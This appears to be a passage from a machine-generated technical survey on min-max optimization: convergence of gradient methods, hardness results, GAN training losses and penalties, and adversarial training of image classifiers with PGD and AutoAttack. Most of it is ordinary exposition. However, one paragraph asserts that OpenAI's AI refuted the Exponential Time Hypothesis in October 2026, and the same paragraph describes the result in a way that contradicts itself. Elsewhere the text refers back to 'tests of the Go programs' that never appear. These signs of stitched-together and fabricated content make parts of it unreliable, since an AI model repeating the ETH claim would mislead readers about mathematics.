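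Larger games of this type split into separate copies of the xy game with different strengths. The strongest copy limits the step size, and the weakest determines how fast the whole game converges. If one copy is a hundred times weaker than the rest, 1,000 extragradient steps at η = 0.1 reduce its distance from equilibrium by only 0.05%. Networks also usually train on small random batches of data, which make the gradients noisy. Extragradient then needs extra measures, such as less noisy gradient estimates or special step-size schedules, to guarantee convergence.

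Gidel, Berard and colleagues also tested these methods on networks that generate small images. Adding extragradient to the standard optimizer Adam raised the inception score, a measure of how recognizable and varied the images are, from 6.05 to 6.38 in one setup and from 7.51 to 7.90 in another. Averaging the weights as well raised the second score to 8.47. But alternating updates, with five opponent steps per generator step, scored 5.45 in the first setup, so the ranking of methods on xy is at best a rough guide to how they rank on image generation.

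### When the order of play matters

The objective xy is convex-concave, so it doesn't matter which player commits first. Neural network objectives usually aren't convex-concave, and then the min-max can exceed the max-min. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that many machine learning problems have a natural order of play. For example, a developer chooses a classifier x, and an attacker who sees it then chooses how to tamper with its inputs. The developer wants to minimize φ(x), the highest payoff the attacker can get against x, and the best x need not be part of a saddle point.

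Finding the best x overall is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a *local minimax point* if there is a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x\* and y\*,

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y\*

The left-hand inequality means that he cannot gain from a small change. The right-hand one means that she cannot gain from a small change either, once he has responded. At a local saddle point, she cannot gain from a small change even if he does not respond.

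Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² and the other chooses y to maximize it. The origin is not a saddle point, because if y stays at 0, the minimizer can lower f by moving x in either direction. But it is a local minimax point, because the maximizer's best response to x is y = 5x/2, which makes f equal to 5.25x², so any move away from x = 0 raises f once the maximizer responds. If x and y must both lie between −1 and 1, the min-max is 0. The max-min is −1, because the minimizer can answer even the maximizer's best choice, y = 0, with x = 1.

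Here unequal learning rates do matter. If both players use a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates spiral outward by 10% per step. If she reduces hers to 0.01, they spiral inward by about 8% per step, because he can now keep up with her. Jin and colleagues prove that as his rate grows relative to hers, the stable limits of gradient descent-ascent become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio, the method can miss some of these points or converge to points that are not local minimax.

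A local method can fail to reach even the best x overall. Suppose one player chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, and the other chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. The best x is 0, to which y = π and y = −π are equally good replies. At y = π, the slope in x is 0.2π, so gradient descent pushes x below 0. The maximizing player should then jump to near −π, but gradient steps keep y near π. If some procedure can find a nearly best y for every x, the minimizing player can take gradient steps against that y instead. Jin and colleagues show that this approaches a nearly stationary point of φ(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over y. Robust training of classifiers tries to use this method.

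### Cycles with no solution on them

Gradient methods can also settle into a cycle. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) add a small term to the first game, giving xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4). In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius r, y² is r²/2 and y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is zero when r² = 4/3. The players drift toward that circle from either side and end up circling near it, where no point has a zero gradient.

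Extragradient does not escape if its step sizes shrink over time, as the usual theory requires. Its inward pull per step is proportional to η², while the outward drift is proportional to ηε, so the drift is larger when the steps are small enough. Hsieh and colleagues prove that optimistic and alternating updates have the same problem, and Adam also failed in their tests.

The origin is not a solution of this game, since one player gains by moving away from it. A second example has a good, stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it. Players who start outside that cycle move away to another cycle. Averaging their positions gives a single point, which looks like convergence, but that point is not stationary. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

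### How hard the search can be

No algorithm can be fast on every such game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. This is true even if the algorithm only has to find a point where a step of gradient descent-ascent, stopped at the edge of the allowed region, barely moves either player. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example has 2ᴺ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A short program returns the neighbours of any point. Given a point where a line begins, the task is to find any other end of a line. One must exist because the line has to stop somewhere. But with N = 100, following the line could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A fast algorithm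 for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast way to solve every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-hard when the players have joint constraints, so that one player's choice limits the other's. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, showed that the problem is hard even for objectives that are quadratic in x and linear in y. Both proofs encode a hard problem by making the players choose nearly the same point. The joint constraint has to enforce this because, in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by matching the other's choice, the other gains by moving away.

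Players in machine learning usually choose their weights independently. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proved that min-max optimization is still PPAD-hard when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. The proof uses the distance between the players' numbers to represent a bit in a circuit. If all the bits are consistent, they solve one PPAD-hard problem. If a bit is wrong, the players' numbers for that bit must be close together, and those numbers solve a second PPAD-hard problem embedded there.

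Two later results give lower bounds on how many queries an algorithm needs if it can only query the objective and its gradient. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved that this number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A single player minimizing a smooth objective needs only about 1/ε² queries to find a point that is stationary to within ε. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026) studied games in which each player chooses one number, such as the game with objective xy. Deterministic algorithms can need on the order of 1/√ε queries, which is ten times as many for every two extra digits of accuracy. If the objective is convex-concave, the number of queries grows only with the number of digits.

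*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, with a machine-checked proof in October 2026. This does not undermine the hardness results. PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if PPAD contains problems that no such algorithm can solve, and a faster but still not polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute that assumption. The query bounds need no unproven assumption.

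The hardness results rule out a fast method with a guarantee for all smooth objectives, so any guarantee for a fast method has to use some special structure of the game. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness explains why adversarial training is so often unstable. The proofs don't establish this, because they use objectives built to encode circuits and leave open whether networks trained on photographs or text produce anything similar. Finding the global minimum of a single network's loss is also hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training works well, and a generator can be useful without being at a stationary point.

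### Can one pair of networks replace a mixture?

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, found one such structure. In a game between a network that generates images and a critic that scores them, the payoff is the critic's average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones. Although this payoff is neither convex nor concave in the weights, it is linear in the critic's scores and in the distribution of generated images. The game would therefore have a value if the players could mix several networks.

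A single network can imitate a mixture of smaller ones. A generator can imitate an even mixture of ten small generators by dividing its random input into ten equal ranges and running a different small generator in each. A wider critic can contain several small critics and average their scores. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows how to average the strategies of neural networks, although the combined network has to be larger.

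Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues use this to prove that a pair of networks exists in which neither player can lose more than about ε to any sufficiently small opponent. If the main networks have p weights each, the guarantee covers only opponents with roughly ε√p weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For 100 million weights and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 weights. The theorem also does not show that gradient training finds the pair, and its proof covers only generators with a single random number as input.

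One experiment used gradient descent-ascent to train two small networks on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides an army among battlefields, in this case three. The networks learned to avoid easily beaten plans, such as splitting the army evenly or putting all of it on one battlefield. Over 40 runs, the loss to a best response fell during training, as did the size of the gradient. These results are encouraging, but the game is tiny compared with image generation.

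### Diagnosing a training run

The loss curve alone can be misleading. When alternating updates circle the origin in the xy game, the payoff averages almost exactly zero, which is also the value of the game, so a smoothed curve makes the players appear to have converged. It is better to also record the size of each player's gradient and weights, without smoothing, and to save copies of both networks regularly.

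| What the curves show | Likely problem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradients grow by a steady percentage | Divergence | Halve both step sizes. In the xy game, this cuts the growth over 1,000 simultaneous steps from 145-fold to 3.5-fold. |
| Losses swing regularly and gradients level off above zero | Cycling | Play saved copies against each other. In a cycle, newer copies do not reliably beat older ones. |
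| The payoff stays near one player's best possible result and the loser's gradient is close to zero | One player overpowering the other | Freeze the winner and train new opponents from fresh starting weights. |
| Losses are flat and both gradients are small | Possibly none, but both players may be stuck | Estimate the duality gap. |

If training stops oscillating after a switch to extragradient or optimistic updates, the old update rule was probably the cause. If it still oscillates at small step sizes, the objective may have an attracting cycle, and a different learning-rate ratio or a penalty may help. Averaged weights can stop changing at a point that is not stationary, so it helps to check the gradient at the average itself.

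When one player is overpowering the other, one test is to freeze the winner and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent does well, the old one was stuck, and giving the weaker player more steps or a higher learning rate may help. If every new opponent fails, the next thing to try is a larger network.

Researchers can estimate the duality gap by training a new opponent against each frozen player, as in the tests of the Go programs, and adding the two gains. As in those tests, weak opponents make the estimate too low, so only a large gap is conclusive. The gap tests for a saddle point, and that test is too strict when one player moves first. In that case, researchers can compare versions of the first player by how much each loses to a newly trained opponent.

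## Training a generator against a discriminator

The best-known game between two neural networks is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. A generator turns random numbers into images. A discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image x came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained both networks on a single payoff:

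V = (average of log D(x) over real images) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images)

The discriminator's updates raise V, and the generator's updates lower it.

### What the generator minimizes

Let p(x) be the probability of image x in the data and g(x) its probability in the generator's output. The image contributes p log D + g log(1 − D) to V. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − g/(1 − D), which is zero at

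D = p/(p + g)

This is the discriminator's best response. Let m = (p + g)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Substituting the best response into V gives

V = −log 4 + KL(p, m) + KL(g, m)

where KL(p, m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all images. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero only if g equals p. The best generator therefore reproduces the data exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, and V is −log 4, or −1.386.

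Suppose the only possible images are a cat and a dog, each half of the data, and the generator produces the cat 90% of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 for the cat and 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for the dog. The payoff is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 = −1.183

This is 0.203 above the optimum, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.102.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and the generator's distribution itself moves in small steps. Real training changes the generator's weights instead, and they acknowledge that the proof does not cover this.

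### Missing images and vanishing gradients

If the generator trains for too long against a fixed discriminator, its images can lose most of their variety. This is called *mode collapse*, where a mode is one of the distinct kinds of image in the data. In the example, the generator lowers V the most by producing only dogs, because the dog has the higher D. The discriminator's best response is then 1 for the cat and 1/3 for the dog, so the generator's new best response is to produce only cats.

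Training the discriminator for longer can leave the generator with almost no gradient to learn from. The discriminator calculates a score s for each image and converts it to a probability that the image is real, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The generator is trained to minimize log(1 − D), whose derivative with respect to s is −D. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001, the derivative is only −0.001, so almost no gradient reaches the generator.

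Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, and within 4,000 steps the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. Their explanation is geometric. If a generator turns 64 random numbers into a 256×256 colour image, its images lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions in a space of 196,608. Real images also seem to lie on a low-dimensional surface, and two such surfaces almost never coincide over any appreciable area. A perfect discriminator then exists, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, however close the surfaces are. In a training run, the discriminator overpowers the generator and V is near its maximum of 0.

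### The usual fix is not zero-sum

Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested training the generator to maximize the average of log D over generated images instead. The derivative of log D with respect to s is 1 − D, which is 0.999 for the image above. This *non-saturating* loss became the usual choice. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the game is no longer zero-sum with this loss.

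If the generator already matches the data and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, the discriminator's payoff is −1.39 and the generator's is −0.69. If the discriminator instead outputs 0.01 for every image, the payoffs are −4.62 and −4.61. Both players do better in the first case, which is impossible in a zero-sum game, even if the payoffs are rescaled. The equilibrium stays the same if the generator can produce any distribution, because both generator losses are lowest for the images with the highest discriminator output. But the game no longer has a single value, so the duality gap and its guarantees no longer apply.

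Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, against the best discriminator, the new loss follows the gradient of KL(g, p) minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a generator that never produces dogs, this quantity is only 0.69 − 0.43 = 0.26. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, minimizes KL(p, g), which would be infinite for this generator. They concluded that this explains why GANs make convincing images but leave out parts of the data. The tutorial argues against this explanation because GANs that minimize KL(p, g) also produce few modes, often fewer than the network could represent. It attributes the missing modes to the training procedure, and the switching between cats and dogs shows how training could cause them even with the original loss.

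### Discriminators that cannot notice what is missing

Better training would not remove every cause of mode collapse. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) considers a generator that produces only a fixed random sample of real images. If the discriminator has w weights, a sample of about w/ε² images is enough to keep its advantage below ε, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This is because networks of a given size can compute only a limited number of meaningfully different functions, and a large enough sample gives nearly the same average as the full distribution for all of them at once. With a million weights and ε = 0.1, the sample would have about 100 million images, a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

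Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test for this, based on the birthday paradox:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Check by eye whether any pair is a duplicate.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct images.

For a standard GAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of 400 generated images were enough to find duplicates, which suggests that the generator could produce about 160,000 distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, batches of only 50 were enough for cars and frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images of each. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorized the data. Diversity grew almost in proportion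 to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory suggests. The test can give a low estimate when a generator produces a few images very often and many others rarely, but that imbalance is also a failure to learn the data.

*The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a Princeton course, describes it as an open question whether a much larger discriminator would prevent mode collapse, because the generator's loss is usually hard to reduce against such a discriminator.

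### The Wasserstein loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the payoff so that the generator gets a useful gradient even when its images do not overlap with the data. Suppose the real points lie on a vertical line and the generated points on a parallel line at distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so its gradient is zero and gives the generator no direction. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it equals θ, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer.

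The Wasserstein distance equals the largest possible gap between a critic's average score on real images and its average score on generated ones, provided the slope of its scoring function never exceeds 1. Using this gap as the critic's payoff makes the game zero-sum again. To limit the slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. They called this method "clearly terrible" because loose limits slow the critic's training and tight ones can make gradients vanish. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that pushes the critic's slope toward 1.

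Arjovsky and colleagues argued that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. This holds for an ideal critic, but a real critic is a network of limited size, and Arora and colleagues showed that such a network, like other discriminators, can fail to detect missing modes.

### Games with no equilibrium

Built-in restrictions usually prevent a generator from matching the data exactly, and the game may then have no equilibrium. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved that no equilibrium exists for several losses when the data follow a normal distribution wider than the generator can produce.

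For instance, suppose the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard normal and |w| ≤ 1. With the Wasserstein loss, the generator's best choice if it commits first is w = 1 and u = 0. The critic's best response is f(x) = |x|, because the data lie further from zero on average than the generator's output, and the payoff is 0.80. If the critic keeps that f, the generator can lower the payoff to −1.40 by moving to u = 3. The min-max is 0.80, but the max-min is 0 because the generator can answer any critic by putting all its output where f is highest.

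Mixed strategies solve this game. If the generator also draws u at random from a normal distribution with variance 3, its output has variance 1 + 3 = 4 and matches the data exactly. More generally, Arora and colleagues proved that a mixture of about w/ε² generators, where w is now the number of weights in the discriminator, is enough for an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator can do no better than guess. Their practical version, with five generators and five discriminators, raised the inception score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single pair five times as large scored 7.34. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not show that gradient training finds such a mixture or that the mixture covers every mode.

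Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 steps, then froze the discriminators and continued training the generators. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly and its images became worthless. The networks had therefore not reached an equilibrium, although the generators had been producing good images.

The *proximal equilibrium* has been proposed as a better target. It lets the discriminator adjust near its current position before the payoff is calculated. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that with no adjustment this equilibrium is an ordinary saddle point, and with unlimited adjustment it is the solution to the game in which the generator moves first.

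### Gradient penalties and relativistic losses

A penalty on the discriminator's slope can stop the players from circling. Suppose every real image is the number 0, the generator outputs the number x, and the discriminator is f(t) = −yt. The Wasserstein payoff is then xy, the game in which simultaneous updates spiral outward. Subtracting (γ/2)y² from the discriminator's payoff penalizes any nonzero slope. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 1, the players spiral inward by about 5% per step. A penalty that pushes the slope toward 1 would not do this, because the discriminator would keep pushing the generator away from 0 after the generator reached it.

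For real networks, the *zero-centred gradient penalty* is γ/2 times the average squared norm of the gradient of D with respect to the image. R1 applies this penalty to real images and R2 applies it to generated images. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) states that either penalty is enough in theory for training to converge if it starts close to equilibrium.

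A *relativistic* loss changes what the discriminator judges. It scores a real and a generated image together, and its payoff is

log(1/(1 + e^(−(s_real − s_fake))))

With a relativistic loss, the discriminator compares a real image with a generated one, and its score is the log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer about which is real. With an ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past one boundary between real and fake, even if they are all alike. With the relativistic loss, each generated image is compared with individual real images from all parts of the data. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that this removes the bad local minima associated with missing modes, but show that gradient descent can still fail to converge without a penalty.

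They tested the combinations on a dataset with 1,000 equally common modes:

| Loss | Penalty | Modes found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R1 | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

The penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing modes. R1 alone probably failed because generated images are far from real ones early in training, so a penalty on real images hardly affects the discriminator's gradient at the generated images, which is the gradient used to train the generator.

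### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues used the stable loss to build R3GAN, a simplified version of StyleGAN2, a popular GAN for generating faces. They measured the effect of each change with *FID*, which compares statistics of the features an image classifier computes from real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

| Version | FID on 256×256 faces, short training |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
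| Without ten special features | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

"The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!" removed many of StyleGAN2's features, including its system for controlling style, its added noise and a technique for increasing variety within a batch. It kept the R1 gradient penalty, a low learning rate without momentum, smooth resizing between layers, and a network without normalization layers. The new loss improved FID by only 0.8 points, while the new architecture improved it by 4.6, so the loss mainly helped by making training stable enough to change the architecture.

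With full training, R3GAN compared well with the diffusion models in the same tests. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, running a large network at each step, while a GAN runs its network only once to generate a sample.

| Dataset | R3GAN's FID | Best diffusion model in the comparison | Network runs per image for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256×256 | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
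| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

Some GANs had an even lower FID, including StyleGAN-XL with 1.52 on ImageNet at 64×64. Its discriminator contains a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without making the images look better to people. R3GAN's recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, was 0.59 on ImageNet at 64×64, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

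### Adversarial losses in diffusion models

These results show that a GAN can train reliably and do well on standard benchmarks, but the diffusion models in the comparison are older than those in use in 2026. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text. *GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion models as the state of the art for a wide range of tasks, including generating images and video from text. One reason is that they combine high quality with good coverage of the data. They also train on a fixed objective, which avoids the problems of training two networks against each other.

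Their weakness is speed, and adversarial losses can help with that. One approach is to train a new network that needs only a few steps. Oganov and colleagues note that this gives excellent quality at large scale but takes a lot of computing power and memory. Their own method leaves the diffusion network unchanged and trains only the *sampler*, the rule that decides when to run the network and how to combine its outputs:

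1. Start from random noise and generate an image slowly, with many steps.
2. Generate another image from the same noise with the few-step sampler.
3. Adjust the sampler to make the second image more like the first.
4. Also train the sampler against a discriminator, using R3GAN's relativistic loss and both penalties.

A four-step sampler has fewer than 30 trainable parameters, so it cannot exactly reproduce the image a slow sampler produces, and training it only to match that image tends to lose fine detail. Adding the discriminator reduced visible flaws and sharpened details. The full method beat earlier ways of training samplers with similar resources.

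The matching loss should also make mode collapse less likely, because it ties each random input to its own target image. The loss does not depend on the discriminator, so adding it to both sides of a zero-sum payoff leaves the discriminator's best responses unchanged. If the adversarial part is zero-sum, the combined objective is therefore still equivalent to a zero-sum game. At that game's equilibrium, the sampler's output is a compromise between copies of the slow images and images the discriminator accepts as real.

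## Training a classifier against worst-case inputs

A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. To make a network resist such changes, a developer has to choose weights that hold up against an attacker who knows them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the developer's problem as

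minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. An allowed change usually moves no pixel value by more than ε. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The attacker in this game aims only to raise the loss and faces no penalty for any allowed change, whereas real attackers have budgets and aims of their own.

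### An exact solution for linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The attacker can treat each input value separately. Moving value i by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, so

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

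A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attacker lowers the margin by 0.96. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only 0.017, because most of them cancel out.

The developer can now drop the inner maximum and minimize the usual loss at the reduced margin. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the problem is convex in the weights, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes converges to the global minimum.

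### Projected gradient attacks

Deep networks have no such formula, so developers search for the worst change with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which descends on the negative of the loss:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
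4. Repeat the last two steps several times.

*Adversarial training* then updates the weights on the altered image instead of the original. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image. For a linear classifier, this step produces the exact worst case because the gradient has the same signs at every input.

The loss of a deep network is not concave in the pixels, so PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. The usual training method has changed little since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses ten PGD steps and ε = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in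 *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a training update with ten steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The weight update treats the attacker's change to the input as fixed, even though the attacker would respond to new weights. *Danskin's theorem* justifies this when the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change maximizes it. The gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of the loss at that change.

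If several changes to the input tie for the highest loss, training against only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both 0, and two changes give losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. A gradient step of 0.1 on the first loss moves a to −0.1 and b to −0.2. This lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.3. Using the average of the two gradients instead leaves b unchanged and lowers both losses by 0.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method from 2023 that looks for such combinations of gradients.

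The theorem also requires the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a point other than this maximum can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. They relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### From 46% to 75%

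Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, correctly classified 87.3% of test images when they were unaltered and 45.8% when they were altered by a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

Researchers now compare models on a leaderboard called RobustBench, which uses *AutoAttack*, a set of four attacks. AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinarily trained models to below 10% accuracy, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists these leaders:

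| Dataset | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress by this measure has stalled or moved elsewhere.

Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted formulas to the results, and concluded that the previous record holder was too large for the data it had. Their own network, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images, reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. The formulas predict that this accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of the time. The forecast assumes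 the same training method and type of network, so it is more a reason to look for better methods than a limit on what is possible.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the game is defined. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Leaving those out raises the network's score to 79.49%. The count is rough because there were only three human raters, all from the team, but it shows that limiting pixel changes does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. The formula therefore counts some errors against the developer that people would make too.

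Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining the network. Their method replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations an attacker could use. It also removes the gradient at those values, which weakens gradient attacks. Amini and colleagues report that attacks designed around the method lower its score slightly, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

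### Weak attacks and false robustness

As with the Go programs, a test against one attacker gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

A network trained against a weak attack can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a network against FGSM. At the end of training, it classified 75.43% of unaltered images correctly, 94.22% of images altered by FGSM, and none under APGD, a stronger version of PGD. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones is a clear warning of this failure. Mądry and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the narrow range of changes that a one-step attack produces, which a network can learn to recognize. The failure depends on ε. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training gave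 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and 0.00% at ε = 8/255.

A defence can also hide the direction of the nearest harmful changes, which researchers call *gradient masking*. Several checks can expose it:

- **Use an attack without gradients.** It should not beat a gradient attack that has full access to the network. Two defences failed this check in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024).
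- **Plot the loss around an image.** *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a surface full of spikes, caused largely by the defence's random preprocessing. With the randomness switched off, the surface was much smoother.
- **Raise ε until the attack must succeed.** If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε above 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attack.

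*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes adding a gradient-free attack to the test set as the standard remedy, and AutoAttack includes such an attack.

### Robust overfitting

Even with a strong attack, training for too long can make a classifier less robust on test images, an effect Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called *robust overfitting*. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error on attacked test images. It fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

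The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported error was 43.4%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from choosing a good moment to stop. Rice and colleagues also tried regularization and data augmentation, but none of these methods clearly beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled images helped at some points in training, though the results varied widely. A developer should choose the stopping point by testing the model on separate validation images under attack, because choosing it on the test images makes the final score too optimistic.

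### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where a published result existed for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust model's accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

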